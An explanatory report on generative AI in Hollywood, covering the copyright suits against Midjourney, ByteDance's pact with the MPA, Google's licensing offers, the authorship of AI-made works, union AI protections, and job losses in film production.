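
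### The suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed its own suit on 4 September, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. A federal court in California has since combined the cases. The studios claim that Midjourney copied their work and is also responsible for copying by its users.

The studios' case against Midjourney is stronger than the authors' case against Anthropic because much of the studios' complaint concerns the pictures Midjourney produces. The authors didn't allege that Claude gave users copies of their books, but the studios say Midjourney draws recognizable versions of Darth Vader and Buzz Lightyear on request. A judge could decide that the training was fair use and still find that many of the pictures infringe copyright.

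According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney answered that it learns patterns and techniques from its training material as any artist does. It also said that it can't actively police tens of millions of users, and that some of them work for the studios suing it. The comparison with an artist has limits, because an artist who sells drawings of Darth Vader also needs Disney's permission.

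In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to throw out the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement. It relied on a March Supreme Court decision that limited when an internet provider is responsible for its customers' copying. The studios replied that the decision doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios seem to have a point, since an internet provider only carries what its customers send, while Midjourney's software makes the picture. Even if Midjourney wins this argument, it still faces the claim that it copied the films itself.

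The judge had not ruled on that request by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). On 29 September the court approved a plan for Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copies will go into online storage that the studios' lawyers control, and a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out. The studios should then be able to check which of their films are in the collection, which outsiders have had to guess from the pictures.

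The two sides were also due to finish mediation in August, according to Daily Journal's *Why generative AI litigation in Hollywood is ripe for mediated settlement*. The September order suggests they hadn't settled by then. No judge had yet decided whether Midjourney's training was fair use, and the rulings about Anthropic and Meta don't bind the court that will decide that question.

A court order to withdraw or retrain its models may be much more serious for an AI company than damages. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company deliberately infringes, however many copies it makes. The maximum for 100 films would be $15 million, which a successful AI company could probably afford.

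### What ByteDance promised

The studios took a different approach with ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In February 2026 ByteDance launched a video model called Seedance 2.0, and a generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop soon went viral. Charles Rivkin, who runs the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the major studios' trade body, complained that the service had no "meaningful safeguards against infringement" (Mann, 2026, *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*).

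Disney was the first to send ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but didn't say how, according to *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. Other studios also sent letters, as did the MPA on 20 February. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that this was the association's first such letter to a major AI company. The MPA objected both to the clips Seedance produced and to the use of its members' films in training.

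On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what they intend to do. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for keeping "strong guardrails" on ByteDance's video and image models. The memorandum covers the models' use in products including TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the image and video app Dreamina. ByteDance had already added protections to newer versions, including Seedance 2.5, and the two agreed to keep working on these protections.

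The MPA and ByteDance have not explained what their guardrails are, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* and other outlets. A typical system rejects prompts that name a protected character and checks the finished video for a resemblance. Users can get around the first check by describing the character instead of naming it, and the second is difficult at TikTok's scale. In February the MPA had asked ByteDance for clear and verifiable measures, but judging by what the two sides have published, it got a more formal version of the general promise ByteDance had already made.

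The announcement also did not mention training. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that a filter can stop a model from drawing Iron Man but does not settle whether the developer was allowed to train it on *Iron Man*. There is no licence and no sign that ByteDance will pay for past training. The studios may have kept their right to sue over it, but this can't be confirmed without the text of the pact.

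The agreement was probably still worth having. ByteDance is largely beyond the reach of US courts, and a lawsuit could have taken years while users went on making clips. If the filters work even moderately well, the studios will have stopped the most visible copying fairly cheaply.

### Google's offers to the studios

Google has tried to buy permission to use studios' films, including in 2024. The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024) reported that the studios were wary of losing control over how AI companies used their films. Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some programmes from specific divisions. Disney and Netflix refused to license theirs but were open to other kinds of collaboration.

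By late summer 2026, Google executives had reportedly approached several studios about training AI on their libraries and were prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026) attributes this to a *Los Angeles Times* report based on unnamed sources. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had not officially agreed to anything. MediaPost, citing the same newspaper, reports that a studio like Disney might receive about $40 million for granting the right to generate AI content from a single property.

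Permission to train a model on a film is separate from permission to generate new content from it. A studio could let Google's model learn about lighting and movement from *Toy Story* while forbidding users to make videos of Woody. It could also do the reverse, at least in theory. IndieWire's Brian Welk, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), describes Google's investment in A24 as neither an "IP deal nor a data-training deal".

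Google maintains that training on the public web is fair use, but its June policy paper also pointed to paid deals for specialized content, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper*. The same month, Google told a court that YouTube's terms of service give it broad rights to train AI on what people upload, according to Bolies (2026) in *Google Asserts That YouTube’s Terms of Service Allow It to Train AI*. That case concerns music, but studios post trailers on YouTube, so Google could try the same argument against them.

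A licence would still give Google things it can't easily take from the web, such as complete films at full quality and the right to let users generate famous characters. It would also remove the risk of a lawsuit from the studio that granted it. Google made a deal of this kind in October, agreeing to pay CNN, then newly part of the merged Paramount and Warner group, for access to its content for AI training (Keys, 2026, *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*).

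The best reason for a studio to accept an offer to license its library for AI training is that the licence may lose value. Suppose it would sell for $200 million if the courts require a licence, but only $40 million if they decide training is fair use. If both outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth $120 million on average. A studio that cares only about money should take any offer above that, and perhaps a slightly lower one to avoid the risk. A sale would also give the studios another example of a working licence market to show judges.

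A studio can't easily undo a model's training on its films. When the licence expires, Google might have to train a new model to remove the films' influence, and the contract would need to require this. The studio would also be helping a competitor, since Google's YouTube competes with Disney+ for viewers. And the studio may not hold all the rights it would be licensing, because actors have separate claims to their faces and voices.

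Pulliam-Moore mainly objects that Google needs Hollywood's approval more than Hollywood needs Google's tools. A studio that accepts them may help make AI more respectable but alienate its own workers and audience. His evidence about audiences is mixed. Fans of *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* were dismayed to find AI-generated images in its official art book, yet the film made $2 billion. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether earlier publicity about AI would have hurt it.

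The reported $40 million would cover about a fifth of a $200 million franchise film, and granting the right costs the studio almost nothing. But franchises can earn money for decades, and a flood of generated videos could make a character less valuable. A short licence for a few older titles, with a ban on generating their characters, would be much easier to defend than one covering the whole library. It is also close to what Warner was willing to consider in 2024.

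### Why a human has to be the author

Copyright in a film normally begins with the writers, camera operators and editors who make it, and their contracts make the studio the owner. A studio cannot acquire copyright from an AI model in this way, because the model has no rights to transfer.

The main court decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system listed as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that US copyright law requires a human author. The judges noted that much of the law makes no sense for a machine, such as the rule that copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

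Because Thaler had named no human author, the court didn't have to decide how much human work copyright requires. The US Copyright Office addressed this in a report in January 2025. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that each work needs its own assessment. A person can hold copyright in material they created that is still visible in the result, in creative changes they make afterwards, and in a creative arrangement of generated pieces. They keep the copyright in their own work if they use AI as an aid.

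The Office also concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control with current tools. This fits video models, which determine most of the details in a shot themselves. More effort with prompts doesn't necessarily help. Jason Allen told the Office that he had used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with Midjourney, but the Office still refused to register the work when he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated parts. Allen sued over the refusal.

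Courts don't have to follow the Office's report, but it matters in practice because the owner of an American work normally has to apply for registration before suing, and applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated material. An AI company's contract may state that the customer owns the results, but this only prevents the AI company from claiming them. Anyone else can still copy a picture that has no copyright.

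### Three examples

Suppose a crew films two actors arguing on a partial set and uses AI to add a desert behind them, much as Jon Erwin did on *Moses*. People wrote the dialogue, directed the actors and chose the camera angles, so the studio can own the scene and sue anyone who copies it. According to the Copyright Office's report, which covers almost this case, a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds is still protected by copyright as a whole, even if those parts are not protected on their own.

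A competitor might therefore be free to cut out the actors and reuse the desert. That would hardly matter to the studio, because one generated desert is much like another. If AI had designed a new monster for the scene, the lack of copyright protection could be expensive, since competitors might be able to use the monster on toys. The studio would be wise to have a person draw the monster first and then use AI to animate the drawing.

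Suppose an effects artist types a prompt for a burning ship, generates 50 versions and keeps the best. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, neither the prompt nor the choice makes the artist the author of the picture. The artist then repaints the sails, moves the flames and places the ship on a filmed sea. Those changes can have copyright if they are creative enough, which routine sharpening would not be. The footage of the sea already has copyright.

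In January 2025, the Copyright Office registered a picture made in a similar way. Its maker, Kent Keirsey of the AI company Invoke, had repeatedly selected and replaced parts of a generated image, and the registration covers only his selection and arrangement. The studio with the burning ship would likewise own the artist's contribution but not the original generated ship. A competitor would see only the finished frame and would have trouble telling which parts it could legally copy, and that uncertainty may protect the studio more than its copyright does.

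A fully generated short is the riskiest case, though the result depends on what people did besides generating pictures. If someone typed one prompt and the software wrote the story, made the shots and edited them together, probably nobody owns the film, so anyone could put it on their own website and sell advertising beside it.

If a person wrote the script for a short film and edited its AI-generated shots, the studio would own the script and the creative parts of the editing. Someone who copied the entire short would infringe both, but someone who took a single silent shot might infringe neither. The US Copyright Office took this approach to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2023, protecting the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney.

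A studio is in a much stronger position when a generated film uses characters it already owns. If Lionsgate generates a short about one of its existing characters, anyone who copies the character infringes the older copyright, even if the new pictures have no copyright protection of their own. A start-up that generates an original hero has no older copyright to rely on. This protection may be one reason Lionsgate and Runway are starting with existing franchises, although the franchises' popularity is reason enough.

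### Why studios edit footage and look for licensed models

The human-authorship rule favours tools that alter filmed footage. When software removes a stunt wire, the crew's framing and the staging of the fight remain on screen, and the studio keeps its copyright in them. InterPositive's tools fit this rule well, as does Netflix's requirement of written approval before a production generates a main character or a central setting. Both also have explanations besides ownership, since edited footage tends to look better than generated footage and cause fewer arguments with actors.

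Training a model on licensed material addresses a different risk, which is infringing someone else's copyright. Even with Adobe's models, which Adobe promises are "commercially safe", Disney would need to add human work to own a picture that an employee made with a prompt, as it would with Midjourney.

A studio that films real actors still takes a legal risk if it uses a model trained on unlicensed material. If the model puts someone else's copyrighted sculpture in the background, the studio that releases the shot can be liable even if nobody there recognized it. The studio could also lose the tool in the middle of a production. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that a photography company, Evox Productions, is suing Runway and two others over the alleged use of at least 100,000 car photos to train AI. Lionsgate probably isn't responsible for training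 that it took no part in. But if a court ordered Runway to withdraw a model, Lionsgate's productions would lose that model and any private version built on it.

The legally safest choice for shots that appear on screen is therefore to edit filmed footage with a model trained on licensed material. A studio may still prefer a better model whose training material is less certain to be licensed, especially for storyboards, which it doesn't release.

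### Suing some AI companies and working with others

On 11 December 2025, the day Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI, news broke that it had sent Google a letter alleging copyright infringement. Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) reported that Disney had already sued Midjourney and joined Universal and Warner Bros. in suing the Chinese company MiniMax. Disney had also sent a letter to the chatbot company Character.AI, which then changed how it used Disney's characters.

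Disney's approach is mostly consistent, because copyright lets an owner decide who may copy its work. Disney can license Darth Vader to one company and sue another for using him without permission. OpenAI had also changed its policy before the deal. It first expected owners to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora, but agreed to ask for permission after Hollywood complained. Disney's letter to Google might also lead to a licence, since a credible threat to sue usually raises the price.

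The studios are less consistent about training. If OpenAI trained Sora on Disney's films without permission, Disney was about to buy shares in a company that had done what it accuses Midjourney of doing. In the ByteDance agreement, the studios also accepted promises about the model's output and left the training dispute open. They seem more willing to compromise on training than their lawsuits suggest, perhaps because viewers can't see which films a model was trained on, whereas they can recognize a copied character.

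*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported in July that Midjourney wants Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to reveal how they use AI internally. If their employees rely on models trained on other people's work without permission, Midjourney can argue that the studios accept such training when they benefit from it. This could weaken the studios' claim that such training is plainly unfair, though it wouldn't entitle Midjourney to copy *Star Wars*.

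A magistrate judge ordered the studios to give Midjourney some information about their use of AI, but rejected its broader requests as irrelevant or legally protected, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The material could show how far these three studios were "on the sidelines", though companies often keep such evidence confidential.

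## What the union contracts allow

Hollywood's union contracts let studios use generative AI but give some workers a say in how it is used. Actors have much stronger rights than camera operators or animators. For example, a studio may need an actor's permission to change a frame of a film it owns. Writers, actors and directors all agreed new contracts with the studios in 2026.

### Who bargains for whom

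The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios and streaming services. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers, SAG-AFTRA represents actors, including extras and stunt performers, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and their teams. IATSE's main Hollywood contract covers about 50,000 crew members, including editors, camera technicians and art directors, in 13 West Coast unions, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* (2024). A separate agreement covers about 20,000 more elsewhere in the country. The Animation Guild belongs to IATSE but has its own contract.

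| Union | Contract ends | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 1 May 2030 | 90.4% |
| SAG-AFTRA | 30 June 2030 | 91.4% |
| DGA | Mid-2030 | Not published |
| IATSE, West Coast crew | 31 July 2027 | 85.9% |
| Animation Guild | 2027 | 76.1% |

Netflix has signed the main actors' contract and has also had a separate one with SAG-AFTRA since 2019. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*, reported on 17 November that Netflix and the union had tentatively agreed on a new version of the separate contract. They had not yet published its terms, so it could add AI rules to those in the main contract.

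These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A start-up that only sells software employs engineers, not actors, so it has little reason to sign. One that makes its own films can also avoid signing if it hires no union members. Higgsfield, for example, could fill a film with synthetic performers without telling SAG-AFTRA, unless it has signed the contract. Not signing would be harder for Innovative Dreams, because it films well-known actors, and SAG-AFTRA's members aren't supposed to work for producers who haven't signed.

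Visual effects artists are probably the biggest gap in union protection. Many work for outside companies with no union contract, although effects staff at Marvel and Disney voted to join IATSE in 2023. The actors' rules apply to changes a studio makes "directly or through a third party", so a studio can't avoid them by sending footage to an outside effects company. But those rules don't protect the artists who used to make such changes by hand.

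### What the unions won in 2023

Under the contract that ended the writers' strike, AI-generated text doesn't count as a writer's work. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft must disclose that AI generated it and can't use it as a reason to reduce the writer's pay or credit. This dealt fairly directly with the fear that studios would pay writers less to fix AI-generated scripts. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

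SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* required a studio to get an actor's consent to create a digital replica and, in most cases, to give the actor 48 hours' notice before the session. The studio also needed consent to use the replica in new material and had to provide a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, so a general clause allowing any future use would not be enough.

Payment depended on how much work the replica replaced. Suppose an actor earns $2,000 a day and films for one day, and the studio then uses a replica in scenes that would have taken four more days. The studio would owe $8,000 for those four days. It would also owe residuals, the payments performers receive when a film is shown again, if the replica's scenes stayed in the film. But it would owe nothing extra if the actor's fee already covered those days, or if the actor was in the scene and the replica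 only moved them from the front seat of a car to the back. Highly paid film actors on flat fees got no extra payment either.

The 2023 rules on synthetic performers were weak. A studio that wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over payment, "if any". It could still create non-human characters, such as dragons, without notifying the union.

The contract's examples of generative AI were ChatGPT, Midjourney and DALL-E, which then produced text or still pictures. A few months later, OpenAI introduced Sora, which generates video. The new contracts last four years instead of the usual three, so their terms could become outdated in the same way. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) attributes the extra year to the studios' desire for stability.

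### What changed in 2026

The actors gained the most. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a replica made from a film's ordinary footage now has the same protection as one made by scanning the actor. The 2023 definition required the actor's "physical participation", which was becoming a serious loophole because software such as InterPositive's learns from dailies and needs no scan.

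The new contract also sets a minimum payment for replicas the studio didn't create, such as those actors already own. Studios previously needed consent for these but could negotiate any price. Under an older exception, studios don't need consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, including some in satire, docudramas and biographical films.

Several other changes limit what a studio can do with a replica once it has one:

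- It can't use the replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.
- It must restrict access to people with a legitimate business need.
- It remains responsible if it sells the replica, unless SAG-AFTRA approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same rules.
- It needs consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027.

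A studio must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor. It doesn't have to volunteer that reason, so it makes sense for an actor or agent to ask.

The directors focused on control. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up the change as "footage is footage", meaning the director is in charge of it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Studios must also disclose how they plan to use AI when they negotiate a director's employment, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, so a director who dislikes the plan can turn down the job. Once the director is hired, the studio must consult them before using AI on creative elements, but this doesn't give the director a veto.

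The directors' contract also retains a 2023 promise that a person must continue to do guild members' work, and adds an employer-funded training programme. The guild announced on 26 June that members had approved the contract "overwhelmingly", but gave no figures (DGA, 2026).

Writers made modest gains on AI. The WGA kept its 2023 protections and added a right to written notice when a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Actors and directors won similar notice rules.

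### The money the studios refused to share

None of the three unions won a guaranteed share of what studios earn from AI. The writers had asked for payment when studios license their work for AI training, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The studios also wouldn't agree to share revenue from public AI services with directors. Insiders told TheWrap that the AMPTP did not want to negotiate over hypothetical licences when the studios hadn't worked out how to make significant money from them.

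This argument was reasonable in June, after Disney's deal with OpenAI had collapsed. It became less convincing once Google was reportedly ready to pay for studio libraries. The unions can ask for a share whenever a studio notifies them of a licence, but they will have little power to insist on getting it until 2030.

SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose what the industry called the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund as much as it would have paid a human actor. The tax was meant to remove the savings that are the main reason to replace an actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called the proposal a nonstarter because the studios considered synthetic performers hypothetical.

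Members still approved the contracts by large margins, but this is weak evidence that they liked the AI terms. Only about 19% of eligible actors voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The contracts also covered wages, pensions and health insurance. The writers' health fund alone will get at least $321 million in additional contributions, and members worried about losing their insurance might well have accepted limited AI terms.

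### What counts as "significant additional value"

In place of the Tilly Tax, SAG-AFTRA got a promise that studios "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If they can't agree, the union can take the dispute to arbitration, where a private judge can award more in damages than a human actor would have earned.

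The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually want a synthetic performer for something too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. The union would then ask why a digital replica of a real actor couldn't do it. The contract gives the union grounds to ask, because the studio must show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a replica and a human. Crabtree-Ireland sees very little difference between what synthetic performers and replicas can do, so by his reading a studio could rarely show this.

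The studios think the clause leaves them some flexibility. A producer might argue that a cheap synthetic performer leaves more money for a battle scene and so improves the film. SAG-AFTRA would surely reply that this is just a saving. The union seems to have the better argument, since by the producer's reasoning any cut in actors' pay would count as "value", but an arbitrator might disagree.

Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. That may be true for a minor role in a film with a fixed shooting schedule, but is less likely when a producer plans a whole film around synthetic performers and can start the process early.

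No grievance or ruling on the clause seems to have become public by early December 2026. Paul Schrader's *Three Guns at Dawn*, which has AI-generated characters, could become a test case if its producer has signed the contract.

### Crew and animation workers

The AI terms in the crew union's contract date from 2024. Workers can ask their employer for a consultation about AI, a committee will arrange training, and employers can't outsource the use of AI to non-union labour, according to *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool*. Workers who bring their own AI system can charge a rental fee for it, as a sound recordist might for a microphone. The outsourcing rule presumably applies only to work the union covers, so it may do little about effects work that studios have long sent elsewhere.

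The crew's best protection is a rule that an employer can't require anyone to provide AI prompts in a way that displaces a covered employee, according to TV Technology's *IATSE, Major Studios Reach Tentative Agreement on Wages, AI-Use*. An editor could cite this rule if a studio wanted the editor's help automating an assistant's job. The rule would be much harder to use if a tool made a team of ten slightly faster and the studio then hired eight people for the next film.

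Animators have even less protection. Their contract provides for notice and consultation, but they can't opt out of using generative AI or stop studios from training models on their work, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the deal because of its AI terms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024). Voice actors in television animation may be better protected than animators. In October 2026, they approved a new four-year contract with what Lang (2026) describes in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* as expanded AI protections.

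Crew members and animators can negotiate again in 2027, three years before the actors. They will be able to cite how studios have used AI, which should make it harder for the studios to call the workers' concerns hypothetical.

### What needs consent and what needs payment

The table shows how the actors' contract applies to relighting a face, creating a crowd, training a model on dailies and some closely related uses.

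| What the studio does | Consent | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| Relights a face without changing the performance | Probably not needed | None |
| Substantially changes a performance | Needed, with exceptions | No set amount |
| Uses a replica in scenes the actor would have played | Needed, unless the material stays substantially as scripted | For the days replaced, unless the actor's fee covers them |
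| Reuses a replica in another film | Needed separately | Negotiable above a minimum |
| Repeats footage of extras to fill a space | Not needed | None |
| Scans extras to enlarge a crowd | Needed for the scan, and usually for its use | A day's pay if they aren't otherwise working that day |
| Generates a crowd of people who resemble nobody | Nobody to ask | Unclear |
| Trains a private model on dailies | Not required | None |
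| Licenses performances to train a public AI system | Not required, but the union gets notice if the studio is paid | Open to discussion |

A studio needs consent to alter a performance only if the result is no longer substantially as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". It can also make a long list of changes without consent, including changing cosmetics, continuity and clarity, and adding effects or filters. Relighting a face isn't on the list, but it resembles several changes that are, and the list also includes "other similar purposes".

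A video model can alter an actor's expression while relighting the face. If a worried look comes out blank, the actor could argue that the scene is no longer as performed, while the studio could say it had only added an effect. Netflix's rules are clearer on this point because they require consent for any change to a performance's emotional tone. Making an actor look thirty years younger could cause a similar dispute, since the change is arguably cosmetic but goes well beyond covering a blemish.

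Before the 2026 contract, a studio could have rewritten a scene after filming, altered the actor's performance to match and argued that the result was still "as scripted". Now the only script that counts is one the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene. But studios can still make "an adjustment in dialogue" without consent, and it isn't clear how large an adjustment this allows.

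The rules for generating a crowd depend on how the studio makes it. Repeating footage of the same extras across a picture, called tiling, is an old technique that the 2023 replica rules explicitly exempt. If the studio makes digital replicas of its extras, it needs their consent, and it must pay an extra as a principal performer if it later uses that person's replica in a principal role.

A studio also can't use replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras that the contract covers for a scene. If that number is 85 and the director wants a crowd of 500, the studio must still hire 85 people on union terms. It could already fill the other 415 places with extras outside the contract, and this rule doesn't stop it from using AI instead, so those extras are the most exposed to AI crowds.

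It is less clear whether a studio can generate all 500. The rule about hiring extras refers to "digital replication of background actors", and an invented person isn't a replica. SAG-AFTRA could argue that each generated person is a synthetic performer in a human role, which would require notice and bargaining. The studio could reply that the contract generally treats "performers" and "background actors" as separate groups, and that a blurred figure at the back of a battlefield doesn't give the clear impression of being a real person. The union's argument would be much stronger for a generated shopkeeper standing beside the star.

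A studio has to notify SAG-AFTRA about AI training only when it licenses actors' performances for payment to an unaffiliated company that will use them to train a public, commercially available AI system. If Netflix trains InterPositive's software on a film's dailies, it meets none of these conditions, so it doesn't have to notify the union. Lionsgate's private model with Runway probably wouldn't have required notice either. Disney would have to give notice if it sold Google the right to train a public video model on its films.

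In its contract summary, the WGA describes its rule as covering any "commercial" system that creates outputs. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis, describes a narrower rule that covers only licences to third parties for public systems. If the law firm is right, a studio can train a private model on its scripts without telling the writers' union. The WGA notes that the full contract overrides its summary.

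Actors have more control over what a model produces than over its training. If InterPositive's software creates a missing shot of an actor turning towards a door, the shot probably counts as a digital replica. The studio wouldn't need consent if the turn was in the script the actor received, and it wouldn't owe extra pay if the actor had performed in that scene. If the software puts the actor in a new scene, the studio needs consent and may have to pay for the days the actor would have worked. The studio generally has to get consent again and negotiate a separate fee to use the replica in a sequel.

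## What is known about jobs

The union contracts protect people who have work, and Hollywood has had much less work since 2022. Most of the decline came before generative AI could replace many people, so AI probably didn't start it. It is much harder to tell whether AI is now prolonging the decline.

### How much work has disappeared

Employment in US film and video production fell 36%, from 289,100 people in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The October 2022 figure was a record, and the fall since February 2016 is smaller, at 21%.

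Los Angeles shows a similar pattern. Its yearly job figures come from FRED's *All Employees*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and include jobs in cinemas and music recording. The shoot-day figures come from FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits in the area. The Washington Times (2026) quotes FilmLA's figure for 2022, and FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025.

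| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production jobs, each February | 277,500 | 235,400 | 232,800 | 197,300 | 185,200 |
| Los Angeles film and sound recording jobs, yearly average | 149,900 | 109,800 | 109,600 | 101,100 | – |
| Los Angeles shoot days | 36,792 | – | 23,480 | 19,694 | 14,003 in nine months |

California lost 49,000 of these jobs between 2022 and 2025, according to FRED, and Los Angeles accounted for 48,800 of them.

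Shoot days are a rough measure of work. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* defines one as a single crew's permission to film on location during a 24-hour period. A crew of nine counts the same as a crew of 300, and work on soundstages doesn't count. Jon Erwin shot *Moses* on a Los Angeles soundstage, so it may not have added any shoot days.

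The 2026 total is 7% lower than the total for the same nine months of 2025. It combines three quarterly reports, from FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* in the spring to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* in October (2026).

National employment may have fallen faster in the spring of 2026. The broader category of film and sound recording had 337,400 jobs in March, down 13,300 in a year, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March*. By June it had 321,700, according to Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026). The three-month drop of 15,700 is larger than the drop over the previous twelve months, though the Bureau often revises its monthly figures, and some of the losses may have been in cinemas or music.

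In *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, Fuster (2026) reported in October that many SAG-AFTRA members were struggling to pay their dues and qualify for health cover as jobs declined.

### Causes other than AI

Part of the decline is the end of a boom. Streaming companies commissioned many series while they were competing for subscribers, and by October 2022 production employed about 44,000 more people than just before the pandemic. The companies then spent more cautiously, and employment fell to 233,400 by January 2023, four months before the writers went on strike. That drop of more than 55,000 in three months was so sudden that some of it may be a quirk of the statistics, and employment partly recovered that spring.

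The strikes then stopped much of the remaining work. Production jobs fell from 249,600 in May 2023 to 204,100 in October, rose to 232,800 by February 2024, and then began falling again. The Bureau also names the strikes as a cause of the longer decline. They may have had a lasting effect if studios used the pause to cancel projects.

Studios have also moved work abroad. *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) describes a study that several Hollywood unions commissioned. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*, the study found that the share of major studios' film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the US had dropped from 72% to 43%, and that the equivalent share for television had dropped from 86% to 58%. The unions had a reason to emphasize foreign competition,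 because the industry was asking Congress for a federal tax incentive when the study appeared.

There is, however, other evidence that tax incentives affect where studios film. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles for its fourth season, and its showrunner said California's tax credit made the move possible. In Los Angeles, film and television projects with tax credits had 505 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier. But Fuster (2026) noted in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that production spending has been falling internationally too, so foreign crews haven't simply gained what American crews lost.

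Mergers are more of a worry for the future, since Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. came too late to affect nearly all of these figures. In *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, Hall (2026) reported on a county analysis that found that theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and described the merger as an added risk to jobs. The merger will also make later statistics harder to interpret, because if the merged company cuts staff while adopting AI, outsiders will struggle to tell which job losses were due to the merger and which to AI.

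### Whether AI is adding to the losses

The timing of the job losses doesn't fit well with AI as the main cause. About 82% of the jobs that Los Angeles lost between 2022 and 2025 were gone by 2023, before OpenAI introduced Sora. Nationally, production lost 35,500 jobs in the year to February 2025 and 12,100 in the following year, when studios were using AI more. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have grown.

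*ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) argues from official payroll data that ChatGPT doesn't explain job losses in the wider information sector, which includes film. Several executives McKinsey interviewed for its January 2026 report said AI output wasn't yet good enough to cause much disruption.

This is decent evidence about the past, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless now. The tools have improved quickly, and the steeper job losses in the spring of 2026 came when studios were using them openly. AI could also prevent a recovery in employment without visible layoffs, if studios make more films again but hire fewer people for each.

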